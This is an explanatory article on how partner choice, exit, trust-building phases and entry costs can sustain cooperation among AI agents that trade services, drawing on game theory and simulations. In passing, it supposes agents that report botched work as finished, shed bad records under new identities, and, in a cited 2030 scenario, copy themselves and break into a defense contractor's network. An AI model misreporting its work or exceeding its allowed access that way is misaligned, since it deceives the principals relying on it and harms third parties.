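# Partner choice and exit as decentralized enforcement among AI agents

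## What are partner choice and exit, and how could they enforce cooperation?

Partner choice means deciding whom to deal with, and whether to keep dealing with them, based on how they are expected to behave. Exit means ending an interaction unilaterally, either to find another partner or to go without one. Biologists, economists and social psychologists have studied both as ways to sustain cooperation where no authority enforces it. The question of whether they can do so also arises for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf and have begun to buy from, sell to and delegate to one another.

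An agent that compiles sales reports for a small company might pay other agents each week to merge duplicate customer records and put the dates into one format. If a seller returns a file with a third of the duplicates still in it and reports the job as finished, the buyer can send the file back, delay payment, give next week's batch to another agent, or do the cleaning itself. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, describes a delegating agent with similar options: it can do the task alone, pass it to a sub-agent whose abilities it knows fully, use an outside agent that has already earned its trust, or try a newcomer. The paper also proposes that the delegating agent be able to switch in the middle of a job if the work deteriorates.

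A seller that can foresee losing the buyer over poor work has a reason to clean the file properly. Decentralized enforcement is deterrence of this kind, which comes from the agents' responses to one another and needs no authority to judge and punish them.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is a standard model of the seller's temptation. In this two-player game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised puzzles of this form at the RAND Corporation in 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, Albert Tucker added the name and the prison sentences to explain the idea to an audience of psychologists.

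Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025), in *Repeated games with partner choice*, use a version with only two numbers. Cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b, where b is larger than c. In the data-cleaning trade, leave the price aside. The seller cooperates by working carefully. The buyer cooperates by describing its files accurately, which takes some effort and saves the seller a good deal of guesswork. Say that each of these costs 1 to provide and brings the other side 3. A player's own payoffs are then:

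| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | b − c = 2 | −c = −1 |
| **Defect** | b = 3 | 0 |

The lower row pays 1 more in either column, because a defector saves the cost c and still receives whatever the other player provides. So in a single encounter, a player that wants only the highest payoff for itself defects. If both players do this, each gets 0 instead of the 2 they would get if both cooperated. *Why humans might help strangers* (Raihani and Bshary, 2015) reviews laboratory games in which anonymous players who meet only once frequently cooperate anyway. One explanation it considers is that helping a stranger is a way of finding out who would make a good partner.

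Repetition changes the payoff calculation. Let δ be the chance that an interaction continues another round, and let one player follow Tit-for-Tat, the rule of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made this rule famous with a computer tournament in which fourteen programs submitted by invited game theorists, plus one that moved at random, all played one another. Tit-for-Tat, the simplest entry, won.

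Against a Tit-for-Tat player, steady cooperation earns b − c in every round, for an average total of (b − c)/(1 − δ), where δ is the chance of another round. Permanent defection earns b once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation is therefore at least as good when (b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b, which simplifies to δ ≥ c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, δ must be at least one third. At δ = 0.9, cooperation is worth 20 and defection 3; at δ = 0.2, cooperation is worth only 2.5. A player could also defect once and then cooperate while the other retaliates. This saves c now but forgoes b in the next round, if there is one, so the threshold is the same.

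Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two players who always defect are also in a stable position, since neither gains by being the only one to cooperate. Players can often create the repetition they need. Raihani and Bshary point out that in real life people divide a large favor into small ones and watch what they get in return. Similarly, a buyer can turn one sale into many rounds by sending its records a thousand at a time.

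### Three answers to a cheat

Tit-for-Tat answers defection with defection, which suits players who are stuck with each other. When players can leave, *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection* (Arai, Tooby and Cosmides, 2022) explains, a victim that withholds cooperation to reform a cheat forgoes what it could have earned with the best other partner willing to have it. In the numbers above, a buyer that spends five rounds trading defections with a careless seller while a careful one is available gives up 10.

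Punishing a cheat means inflicting a loss on it at some expense to oneself, as when the buyer spends an afternoon's computing budget documenting the botched file for a dispute. Punishment can work where withholding cooperation hardly hurts, but it has other drawbacks. Some apparent cheats are good partners who made a mistake, and harsh treatment may drive them off or start a feud. Arai and colleagues also review experiments in which observers were less willing to choose punishers as recipients of their help or trust, though in one case they sometimes preferred punishers as providers. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma that allowed both responses, punishing partners drew no more cooperation from them than withdrawing for a round. These findings are about people, mostly strangers in laboratories, and a buyer program may not share their dislike of punishers.

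A victim that leaves has to find another partner. How much the cheat loses depends on its outside option, meaning what it can expect to get once the partnership is over. Hammerstein and Noë (2016), in *Biological trade and markets*, observe that being deserted has much the same controlling effect on a partner as being defected against. The effect is identical when a seller has no other possible buyer. The seller earns 0 in every round after the buyer leaves, just as it would if the buyer stayed and defected forever, so the threshold of one in three still holds. If new buyers are easy to find, the seller loses less and the threat weakens. Worse, the cheat can take its 3 and leave before the victim can respond.

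Partner choice also operates before anything has gone wrong. An agent choosing at the start compares offers and uses whatever it can learn in advance, such as a sample of work or a record of past jobs, while an agent deciding whether to leave can use its own experience. One can occur without the other. Graser and colleagues give their simulated players no information about a new partner's past, so initial pairing is random and players select partners only by leaving. The buyer in the example would usually do both, screening sellers first and then dropping those that disappoint.

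Partner choice and exit differ from central enforcement, in which a court, a platform or another third party establishes what happened and imposes a penalty. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), a study of bargaining language models, points out that such an authority has to know what the two sides agreed. A contract that both sides have approved is one way to inform it. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark that compares mechanisms for sustaining cooperation among language models, classifies repetition as "naturally decentralized" because it needs neither a mediator nor an enforceable payment contract.

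Actual proposals mix the two. Tomašev and colleagues doubt that a central registry of agents would scale, and they favor open market hubs where agents bid for tasks. But they would also write each job into a smart contract, a program that applies the agreed penalties automatically. People rarely trade without any law at all. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that before the regulatory state existed, private bodies supported trade by keeping records of past conduct and running clubs that could exclude members. They add that voluntary exchange itself presumes rules of property and contract. Decentralized enforcement among AI agents would probably depend on some such rules too, and how much it could enforce beyond them is an open question.

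### Origins of the idea

The best-known version of this vocabulary comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which contrasts leaving a declining firm or organization (exit) with complaining to it in the hope of improvement (voice). The buyer that returns the file with a list of errors is using voice.

Experimenters on the prisoner's dilemma took longer to let players leave. In *Selective Play*, Yamagishi and Hayashi (1996) call the traditional design, which locks each player into one pair or group, "forced play". They think very few relations are like this, though they give the United States and the Soviet Union as an example. A few studies in the 1970s and early 1980s included an exit option, but systematic work on what they call "selective play" began only in the late 1980s.

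That work produced a counterpart to Tit-for-Tat called Out-for-Tat. Hayashi (1993), in *From TIT-for-TAT to OUT-for-TAT*, set up a network in which two members of a group play a prisoner's dilemma only if each selects the other, and then held a contest of computer programs, as Axelrod had done for fixed pairs. Out-for-Tat proved effective. A player that follows it gives first priority to its last partner unless that partner has just defected, in which case it looks for another partner instead of defecting in return, as Tit-for-Tat would. Hayashi called the rule "TFT on partner selection" because it is nice, simple, responsive and forgiving, the features credited with Tit-for-Tat's success.

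Biologists approached the subject through competition. *Biological Markets* (Noë and Hammerstein, 1994) uses the example of an invented partnership between a snake that guards a nest and a bird whose tail shades the eggs. Two of the snake's eggs survive without a bird, four with a short-tailed bird and six with a long-tailed one. A bird that the snake accepts gains six eggs of its own, and growing a tail takes resources equivalent to one egg if the tail is short or three if it is long. When only one bird applies, it grows a short tail, because the snake does better by accepting it than by refusing.

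When two birds apply for the one place, the snake chooses the one with the longer tail, and the birds face a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs in the table above. If both keep short tails, each has an even chance of the nest and an expected payoff of 2. If only one grows a long tail, it gets 3 and its rival gets −1. If both grow long tails, which is the actual outcome, each has an expected payoff of 0. The snake profits because the birds cannot cooperate with each other against it.

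Noë and Hammerstein left out cheating to isolate how competition for partners affects the offers partners make, and they suggested that later models treat cheating and competition together. They saw that switching partners can punish cheats but can also protect them. By 2016 they judged that nearly half a century of research had produced few convincing cases of animal cooperation resting on repeated games alone, while support for partner choice was growing steadily. As founders of the approach they are hardly neutral, but their claim is moderate, since they present partner choice as an extension of the older theory and not a replacement for it.

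### AI agents as partners

Nearly all of this theory assumes that individuals stay recognizable from one encounter to the next, as animals and people do, but AI agents may not. Hadfield and Koh consider systems that can take a general instruction, such as to make $1 million on a retail platform from a stake of $100,000, then plan and carry out the necessary transactions themselves. The agents of 2025 and 2026 run mostly on large language models. An agent's principal is the person or organization it acts for. The principal sets the task and ordinarily bears the gains and losses, but does not watch every deal. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, describe an emerging economy in which agents transact too fast for direct human oversight. At such speeds, the buying agent has to decide whether to drop a seller.

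The threat of exit deters a seller only if the loss reaches whatever controls the seller's conduct. That might be a principal who sees sales fall and replaces the agent, or the agent itself, if it pursues future sales and can connect them with the quality of today's work. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) draw a related distinction for legal liability. "Thin" identity ties an AI's actions to a human principal, while "thick" identity sorts AIs into persistent units with stable goals, which sanctions can usefully target. They argue that a penalty on the wrong AI deters nothing. The same must hold for lost sales. It is also not certain that a language-model agent weighs its future as the game assumes. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which models behave much like textbook maximizers of expected utility, but also work disputing that models have stable preferences.

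AI agents look most favorable to partner choice when it comes to search, since an agent can query hundreds of sellers in the time a person takes to telephone one. In Noë and Hammerstein's formal model, when choosers are scarce enough and can sample offers easily, they stay choosy and suppliers provide high value. When sampling is hard, a second outcome is also stable, in which choosers are undemanding and suppliers provide poor goods. Sampling also includes checking the work, because the buyer still has to find out whether the duplicates are gone. In their delegation framework, Tomašev and colleagues count negotiation, verification and the work wasted by switching mid-task as part of the overhead of delegating, which can exceed the value of a small, routine job. Hadfield and Koh also report on a model in which AI "clones" search for matches on people's behalf. In that model, if people differ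 along many dimensions, even slight errors in how the clones represent them make an unlimited search worse than meeting two candidates in person.

AI agents can be copied, which has no close human parallel. A tradesman with a good reputation eventually has to turn customers away, but the operator of a good agent can run more copies of it for the price of the computing. Good partners may therefore be less scarce than they are in biological markets. But copying also makes it harder to tell which agent did bad work. Arbel and colleagues open with a scenario set in 2030, in which a household assistant spawns seventeen copies of itself to improve an internet connection and brings in agents built on other models. When investigators arrive three months later about unauthorized access to a defense contractor's network, some of the agents involved no longer exist, so no buyer could punish them by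 leaving.

Identities are replaceable as well. People have registered names, and firms must register before they can sue. Hadfield and Koh found in 2025 that AI agents lacked equivalent infrastructure. If an agent can easily get a new identity, it can drop a bad record and return under a new name, a practice called whitewashing. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) argues that reputation alone may then fail to discipline the agent.

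Finally, many agents that look like separate sellers may run on the same model. Hadfield and Koh warn that copying one agent within and between firms produces correlated errors that do not cancel out across the economy. If the first seller's model misreads European dates and the other sellers use the same model, the buyer of clean data will get the same mistake after switching.

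## How can leaving deter a cheat who can also leave?

The one-third threshold in the data-cleaning trade was based on the assumption that the seller had no other possible buyer. Most sellers have others, and one that botches a file this week may be working for someone new the next. The standard model of this situation makes conditions as favorable as possible for the cheat. Agents in a large population each play the prisoner's dilemma with one partner at a time. Either partner may leave after any round, and pairs also break up by chance with probability 1 − δ, as when a buyer's company closes. Agents without a partner enter a matching pool and are randomly paired before the next round. They know nothing about a new partner's past.

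*Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara, 2008) analyzes this model. Its motivating examples are workers who shirk, quit and find another employer without mentioning their shirking, and borrowers who default and move to a city where no lender knows them.

### Defect, leave, repeat

If every agent follows Out-for-Tat, all of them cooperate from the first round and each earns b − c per round, which is 2 in the data-cleaning trade. Now suppose one agent instead defects on each new partner and leaves at once. Each new partner cooperates because it doesn't know about the earlier defections, so the cheat earns b = 3 per round, the most any strategy in this game can earn.

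The other agents would therefore do better by copying the cheat, so the population is not in equilibrium, a state in which no agent gains by changing only its own strategy. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara prove more generally that a population cannot be in equilibrium if every strategy in it starts with cooperation, no matter how the agents treat defectors later or how long partnerships tend to last. Universal defection is still stable, as it is between fixed partners.

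Leaving is the heaviest punishment a victim can impose, and it hurts the cheat only to the extent that a new partnership is worse than the old one. Treating the cheat more harshly within the partnership doesn't help. *The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements* (Ghosh and Ray, 2023) points out that the cheat can always leave and start again with someone else, so the victim cannot push the cheat's payoff below what the cheat would get by doing so.

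### The trust-building phase

One way to make new partnerships worse is for every agent to defect for the first n rounds with a new partner, cooperate from then on, and leave any partner that deviates from this schedule. Economists call the opening rounds the trust-building phase. Graser and colleagues admit that the label doesn't fit the behavior perfectly. In their account, both agents build trust by staying when they could leave, not by defecting.

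How long must the opening phase be? A new pair reaches its second round with probability δ, its third with probability δ², and so on. Once the share of pairs at each age is steady, a fraction δⁿ of pairs have finished the n-round opening phase. Each agent in those pairs earns b − c per round and all others earn 0, so agents that keep to the schedule average δⁿ(b − c).

An exploiter sits through the n opening rounds, defects in the next one, when its partner first cooperates, and leaves. Chance may break up the pair before then, so it expects to gain δⁿb from each partnership. Each partnership takes up 1 + δ + … + δⁿ rounds on average. Dividing the gain by the time gives the exploiter an average of δⁿb/(1 + δ + … + δⁿ), and keeping to the schedule is at least as good when

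(1 + δ + … + δⁿ)(b − c) ≥ b.

Subtracting b − c from both sides makes the condition easier to interpret:

(δ + … + δⁿ)(b − c) ≥ c.

The right-hand side is what the cheat saves by defecting once. The left-hand side is the cooperation it gives up during the n rounds of a new trust-building phase, with each round weighted by the chance that the old partnership would have lasted that long.

Graser and colleagues' supplement gives the same condition in another form, b ≥ (1 − δⁿ⁺¹)/(δ − δⁿ⁺¹), with c set to 1. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara's version also agrees once δ replaces their δ², because their δ is the chance that one agent survives to the next round, and a pair continues only if both agents survive.

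Take c = 1 and δ = 0.8. If b = 3, one opening round is enough, since the honest agents average 1.6 and the exploiter 1.33. If b = 2, one round fails, with 0.80 for the honest agents against 0.89 for the exploiter. A second round reverses the order, but the honest agents now average only 0.64 of the 1 that they would get from unbroken cooperation. The cost rises quickly as the benefit from cooperation shrinks:

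| b | Opening rounds needed | Honest agents' average | Unbroken cooperation | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.60 | 2 | 80% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.64 | 1 | 64% |
| 1.5 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 41% |
| 1.3 | 9 | 0.04 | 0.3 | 13% |

Some finite number of opening rounds deters cheating whenever δ is greater than c/b, which is almost exactly the threshold for players who cannot leave each other. Freedom to leave therefore does little to narrow the range of games in which cooperation is possible. It does lower payoffs, by an amount that depends heavily on how long partnerships last. At δ = 0.99 and b = 2, the agents still need two opening rounds, but they keep 98% of the value of cooperation because they rarely have to start again.

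Only some agents need to begin slowly. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara found stable populations that mix agents who cooperate at once with agents who open with a defection. In one of their examples, nearly nine in ten of the agents in the matching pool cooperate from the first round. A cheat that leaves one of these partners risks being matched next with an agent that opens with a defection, and that risk is enough to deter it. The average payoff is about 54, compared with just under 50 if everyone opened with a defection and 55 for unbroken cooperation. The example favors trusting strangers, though, because an agent loses only 1 when exploited, in a game where mutual cooperation brings 55. Evolutionary simulations can test whether a population would reach such a mixture, or any cooperative equilibrium.

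### Smaller entry costs

A whole round of mutual defection is often a larger penalty than deterrence requires. Ghosh and Ray, restating and extending their 1996 model, work out the smallest penalty that deters cheating. Suppose each agent gives up an amount F whenever it starts a partnership, and partners then cooperate from the first round. Honest agents give up F only after a chance break-up, so they average b − c − (1 − δ)F. The serial cheat gives up F in every round and averages b − F. The two averages are equal when F = c/δ.

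With c = 1 and δ = 0.8, F is 1.25 for any b. Honest agents keep 1.75 if b = 3 and 0.75 if b = 2, a little more than they keep after whole rounds of defection. Ghosh and Ray prove that when all agents follow the same norm and can find new partners freely, no norm leaves them better off than this.

A gift can serve as the payment. In *Gift Giving and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Carmichael and Macleod (1997) use an evolutionary model to show that a custom of giving gifts at the start of a relationship can lead to trust, and that the gifts may have little practical use. Ghosh and Ray mention expensive engagement rings and lavish business dinners. The gifts must be worth less than they cost, because otherwise two new partners who exchanged them would each get their money back, and a serial cheat could repeatedly start over at no loss.

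Partners can get the same payoff without burning anything by starting small. Suppose b = 3 and costs and benefits shrink in proportion to the size of the batch. The buyer can then send 375 records in the first week and 1,000 in every later week. Cheating on the small batch gains very little. A seller that behaves well on the small batch and cheats on the first full one averages 1.75, the same as an honest seller. With b = 2, the partners need to start more slowly, exchanging nothing useful in the first round and about 69% of a full batch in the second.

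A delay in finding a new partner can also deter a cheat. Economists have long argued that the risk of unemployment keeps workers from shirking, and both pairs of economists apply this idea to partnerships. If agents earn nothing while they search and b = 3, an average wait of 0.71 rounds deters the cheat even when everyone cooperates from the start.

| What makes a new start costly (c = 1, δ = 0.8) | Needed if b = 3 | Honest average | Needed if b = 2 | Honest average |
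|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual defection | 1 round | 1.60 | 2 rounds | 0.64 |
| Small first exchange | 37.5% of full size | 1.75 | nothing, then 69% | 0.75 |
| Useless gift or fee | 1.25 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Wait for a partner | 0.71 rounds | 1.75 | 1.67 rounds | 0.75 |

The fast search that lets AI agents replace a partner quickly also removes the deterrent in the last row, because a bad seller may find its next victim just as quickly. Agents that rematch instantly would need one of the other three deterrents.

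### Why would two strangers bother?

When every new partnership begins with an entry cost, such as a gift or a slow start, no agent can gain by breaking the norm alone. But two agents who have just met would both gain by agreeing to skip the entry cost. Neither would then be tempted to cheat, since a cheat would still face that cost with its next partner. If every pair skips it, however, a cheat loses nothing by moving to a new partner, and defecting and leaving becomes profitable again. Ghosh and Ray regard this as the real difficulty with gifts and slow starts.

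Ghosh and Ray solve this by giving strangers their own reason to be cautious. If some agents in the matching pool are habitual cheats who care only about the current round, a small first exchange tests a new partner at little risk, and a patient agent wants to run that test whatever the rest of the population does. Because all patient agents run it, everyone still loses something by starting over with a new partner. They show that if there are enough habitual cheats, the freedom of pairs to renegotiate does not reduce the best payoff that patient agents can achieve.

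With b = 3, c = 1, δ = 0.8 and payoffs proportional to the size of the exchange, the model's conditions require about 24% of the matching pool to be habitual cheats. That is only about 7% of all agents, because cheats return to the pool after every round while patient agents mostly stay with each other. With fewer cheats, strangers would trust each other too quickly for the threat of starting again to deter cheating.

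Field studies that Ghosh and Ray review are consistent with gradual starts. Moneylenders in the Chambar district of Pakistan gave new clients a small "testing loan". Research in Thailand, Vietnam and Madagascar found that credit terms improve as a relationship ages. When political violence disrupted supply in Kenya, rose exporters cut deliveries less to their older clients. These findings don't isolate the deterrent effect, because a lender that is only learning who repays would also start small, and bad borrowers drop out, which makes old relationships look better on average.

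### Planning the opening

The prisoner's dilemma offers only two actions, but real trades often have intermediate ones. *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts* (Berker and Conitzer, 2024) looks for the best sequence of actions for all agents to agree on in any symmetric two-player game. Anyone whose partner departs from the sequence restarts it with someone new. If agents value future payoffs enough, the best sequence always begins with a finite "hazing" period, the paper's name for the trust-building phase, and then repeats forever the action with the highest joint payoff.

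In the main example, two partners earn 4, 5 or 8 each when both play the low, middle or high action. An agent that defects gets 11 if its partner plays the middle action and 14 if its partner plays the high action. The best plan is to play one low round, one middle round, and high rounds after that. Compared with earning 8 every round, an agent loses 4 + 3 = 7 in the two opening rounds, which is more than the 6 it would gain by defecting in a high round. Without the middle round, the opening loss is only 4, and a cheat that leaves after each defection alternates between 4 and 14, for an average of 9. Two low rounds would also deter cheats, but the opening loss would be 8.

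For very patient players, the general rule is that an agent's losses so far in the opening must exceed what it could gain, over the steady payoff, by defecting now. In the prisoner's dilemma this becomes n(b − c) > c, which is the earlier condition with δ close to 1. Payoffs don't always rise from round to round in the opening with the smallest total loss. Berker and Conitzer give a case in which the second round has to be worse than the first, because the worse action is safe only once the partners have something to lose.

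Finding the opening that sacrifices the least payoff is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. This matters little in practice, because the paper's two exact algorithms ran quickly on randomly generated games, and a third algorithm gets as close to the optimum as the user likes.

*Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker, 2025) extends the analysis to partners with different roles, such as buyers and sellers. The opening that deters cheating with the least loss can treat such partners unfairly. In one of the paper's games, both partners eventually earn 99 per round, but this opening gives one of them 5 and the other 50 in the first round. An agent may also want to leave without having cheated. If two agents take turns cleaning each other's data, the one helped first can leave before its turn to help. A workable sequence therefore has to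 make staying worthwhile for each partner after every round.

### What AI agents could use

Berker and Conitzer note that the problem is especially relevant to AI agents such as trading bots, which may be able to hide their identities more easily than people can. An entry cost suits such agents because it does not depend on identifying them, so a cheat that returns under a new identity has to go through the opening again. The drawback is that honest newcomers and agents who lost a good partner by chance have to go through it too.

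Of the methods above, starting small is the natural choice for work that divides into batches. A program can calculate the size of the first batch and keep to it. Starting small wastes the value of the records the buyer holds back and adds the expense of checking an extra, smaller delivery. It doesn't work for a job that can't be divided, such as moving a company's whole database to a new system over a weekend, because the first exchange is also the largest.

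For those jobs a payment is more practical. An agent with a payment account could send money to an address from which nobody can retrieve it, and show its partner the record. The amount has to rise with the gain from cheating. If skimping on a job would save the seller $1,000, then at δ = 0.8 each side has to destroy $1,250. No entry cost can make honest work more profitable than skimping when the job will never recur, because the seller has no later rounds to lose.

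A flat fee to a marketplace for each new partnership would deter cheats equally well, and the money would go to the marketplace instead of being wasted. The marketplace would only need to know that a partnership is new, not judge anyone's conduct. But two agents that met there could avoid the fee by dealing elsewhere, so the pair would face the same temptation as before. A refundable deposit would waste even less, because honest agents would get it back. But someone would have to hold the deposit and decide who behaved well, so enforcement would no longer be decentralized.

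Opening with deliberate defection seems the worst option for software agents. It wastes more than the other three options, and an honest agent that hadn't learned the convention would mistake its partner's first move for cheating and leave. Any agreed opening has this problem to some degree, because agents built by different companies would need to expect roughly the same one.

The model assumes that each agent has a single partner at a time, so leaving frees a cheat to take the next victim. This fits AI agents badly, because a seller that can start another copy of itself for every buyer could have served the next one anyway. Cheating the present buyer frees no capacity and loses the seller the rest of that partnership. The old threshold of δ ≥ c/b is then sufficient even if everyone cooperates from the first round, without a slow start. This holds only while computing is cheap enough that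 the seller never has to turn a buyer away. The seller's ability to copy itself also does not deter a buyer from cheating if the buyer has just one batch of records a week to hand out and can give it to a different seller each time.

Any information about a partner's past would reduce the need for entry costs. In *Voluntarily Separable Prisoner's Dilemma with Reference Letters*, partners who reach the cooperative phase can write each other letters to show their next partners. Nobody can verify a letter's contents, but its existence alone shortens the trust-building phase.

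## Does the freedom to leave raise cooperation overall?

The freedom to leave helps both cheats and their victims. A seller can botch a file and move on to escape retaliation, but the buyer can also drop the seller to avoid further losses. In the last section, this freedom also put honest agents at a disadvantage, because they had to begin every new partnership slowly. Whether leaving raises or lowers cooperation across a population depends largely on whom the leavers meet next.

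### Who is waiting in the matching pool?

Suppose 900 of 1,000 agents are reliable and always cooperate, and the other 100 are unreliable and always defect. Everyone leaves an unreliable partner after one round. Each round, 5% of the partnerships between reliable agents end by chance.

All 100 unreliable agents are back in the pool before every round. Most reliable agents are not, because they have partners they want to keep. Suppose 90 reliable agents are in the pool. It then contains 190 agents, so each reliable agent has a 100 in 190 chance of drawing an unreliable partner. About 47 of the 90 do, and they return to the pool after one round. The other 43 join the 810 reliable agents already in good partnerships, and 5% of these, again about 43, then return to the pool by chance. Since 47 and 43 make 90, the pool has the same make-up in every later round. In this steady state, reliable agents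 make up 90% of the population but only 47% of the pool.

The result is assortment, the tendency of cooperators to have cooperators as partners more often than chance would give. A reliable agent has a reliable partner 95% of the time, and an unreliable agent only 47% of the time. If all agents drew new partners from the whole population every round, both figures would be 90%. With b = 3 and c = 1, the difference is enough to reverse who earns more:

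| | Reliable agents' average | Unreliable agents' average |
|---|---|---|
| New random partner every round | 1.70 | 2.70 |
| Free to leave or stay | 1.84 | 1.42 |

Nobody in this example retaliates, and nobody knows anything about a stranger's past.

The reversal happens only when enough of the pool is unreliable. If only 1% of agents are cheats, 85% of the pool is reliable, and cheats earn 2.56 while everyone else earns 1.97. The lone cheat in the last section is the extreme case. If agents adopt whichever behavior earns more, cheats spread until they make up about 4% of the population. At that point both types earn about 1.92, and any additional cheats would earn less than reliable agents. More than a third of the pool is then unreliable, although 96% of the population cooperates.

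The share of cheats depends on how long good partnerships last. If 20% of these partnerships end by chance each round instead of 5%, cheats level off at 25% of the population, because many more reliable agents are in the pool, where cheats can exploit them. Reliable agents also need to be common enough to meet each other. With the 5% break-up rate, they earn less than the cheats if they make up less than about 4% of the population.

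Cooperators and defectors also coexist stably in an "opting out" model, cited by Russell, Nugent and Bara (2026) in *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks*, in which pairs stay together only if they cooperate. Some agents in this model never cooperate, and leaving limits their number without eliminating them. In the mixed populations that Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara found, by contrast, the cautious agents defected at first but cooperated later.

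The sellers a buyer can find at short notice are therefore likely to be worse than sellers in general. The effect should be weaker among AI agents if good sellers take on new customers by running extra copies of themselves.

### Simulations with and without leaving

An example with two fixed types of agent cannot show which strategies would develop if agents could also retaliate, forgive or start slowly. Graser and colleagues studied this with a simulation that represents each strategy as a finite automaton. Each of an automaton's internal states prescribes cooperating, defecting or leaving, and the partner's last action determines which state comes next. Tit-for-Tat, for example, needs only two states. Random mutations can eventually turn any automaton into any other, so the simulation isn't limited to strategies the researchers thought of in advance.

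Each simulated population had 100 agents. Strategies with higher payoffs produced more offspring, with roughly one mutation for every 250 offspring. The researchers set c at 1 and varied b from 1 to 6 and δ from 0.01 to 0.95. They ran every combination twice, once with automata that could leave and once with automata that couldn't.

In every combination, cooperation was at least as high when agents could leave as when they could not, and it averaged 42% higher over the whole range. This is a relative difference, equivalent, for example, to a rise from 50% to 71% cooperation. Even in the most favorable combination, agents that could leave cooperated only 78.5% of the time.

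Graser and colleagues warn against reading much into the 42%, because they chose somewhat arbitrarily to stop at b = 6. Stopping at 5 would have given a larger figure and stopping at 7 a smaller one, presumably because cooperation does well when it is very profitable, even if agents cannot leave. The range also includes many games with no cooperative equilibrium under either rule. The direction of the effect is more informative than its size, and it stayed the same when the researchers changed how mutations worked.

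This result is compatible with the proof in the last section that, once agents can leave, no equilibrium has everyone cooperating from the first round. The simulated populations never settle permanently. They move back and forth between cooperation and universal defection, so their average level of cooperation depends on how long each phase lasts. Leaving tends to lengthen the cooperative phases and shorten the phases of defection.

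### Is it better to leave or to retaliate?

To explain the longer cooperative phases, Graser and colleagues compare two strategies that differ only in how they punish. Both defect in the first round of a partnership and then cooperate. If the partner defects after that, a retaliator stays and defects until the partnership ends, while a leaver returns to the pool.

Retaliators limit a single permanent defector's gains much better than leavers do. With b = 3 and δ = 0.8, a defector among retaliators gets 3 once from each partner and then nothing until chance ends the partnership, so it averages 0.48 per round. Among leavers it averages 1.33, as calculated in the last section, because their leaving frees it to exploit someone else.

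Leaving becomes the better defense as defectors multiply. The following figures, calculated from the same model, give the lead in average payoff that each kind of cooperator has over permanent defectors:

| Defectors' share of the population | Leavers' lead | Retaliators' lead |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.27 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| 90% | 0.21 | −0.03 |

When half the population defects, half the retaliators are stuck in worthless partnerships. Leavers abandon such partnerships after two rounds and keep the good ones, so they spend most of their time with other leavers.

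In a population with both leavers and retaliators, a victim that stays with a permanent defector and defects in return earns 0 from then on. If it leaves, it may find a cooperator and start a partnership worth 8 on average, or it may meet another defector and lose 0.8. Leaving is therefore better if more than one in eleven agents in the pool is a cooperator.

When cooperators are rarer than that, their average payoff is negative whether they retaliate or leave, while defectors never incur c and so cannot earn less than 0. Retaliators therefore do better than leavers only when defectors already do better than both. Graser and colleagues prove the result for all values of b and δ, and for longer opening phases.

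Most breakdowns of cooperation in the simulations begin with harmless mutants, which are agents that have lost the ability to punish. In a fully cooperative population nobody needs to punish, so these mutants earn as much as anyone else and can become common by luck. Defectors can then exploit them. If the rest of the population consists of retaliators, all agents keep the partners they were given, and assortment doesn't arise. If the rest are leavers, they get away from the defectors, while the mutants stay with them and do badly. The defectors' arrival therefore reduces the number of mutants available to exploit. This protection works only if defectors appear before the mutants have taken over completely, so its strength depends on how often mutations occur.

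Universal defection also ends sooner when agents can leave. When they can't, the escape from defection begins with agents that defect first but would reciprocate cooperation. Because nobody cooperates first, these agents earn the same as everyone else and may spread by chance. A mutant that cooperates first can then succeed, but only if partnerships last long enough to make up for its initial loss.

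The option to leave adds a route to cooperation that has no such condition. It starts with agents that defect and then leave at once, which doesn't lower their payoff when every partner is equally bad. If these agents take over, a mutant can defect in the first round, stay, and cooperate only if its partner has stayed too. Agents that always leave gain nothing from this mutant, because they are gone before it cooperates. When two such mutants meet, both stay and earn b − c in each later round, so staying becomes a signal of willingness to cooperate. In simulations with δ = 0.9, populations with the option to leave spent less time on average in universal defection than populations without it, at various values of b.

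The option to leave thus affects more than how a victim can punish. The earlier paper *Leave and Let Leave* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo, 2014) calls its mechanism "a sufficient condition" for cooperation to emerge through evolution. The simulations of Graser and colleagues support a weaker claim, since cooperation remained rare when b was low or partnerships were short.

### Choosing among known candidates

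Agents in these models learn what a partner is like only by dealing with it. By contrast, *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (Roberts, 2015) studies a population in which everyone can see everyone else's record. The agents live in groups of 100 and take turns as donors. A donor can give up 1 unit of payoff to give another agent 2, and its record is good if it gave at its last opportunity and bad if it didn't. The same two agents meet so rarely that a donor can't count on the recipient to return the favor, so it can expect to benefit from giving only if its good record attracts help from others.

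When the simulation assigned recipients at random, agents gave 52% of the time, and populations cycled between giving and refusing. When donors could search their group for a recipient with a good record, they gave 96% of the time. The average was the same when the starting population contained only agents that never gave.

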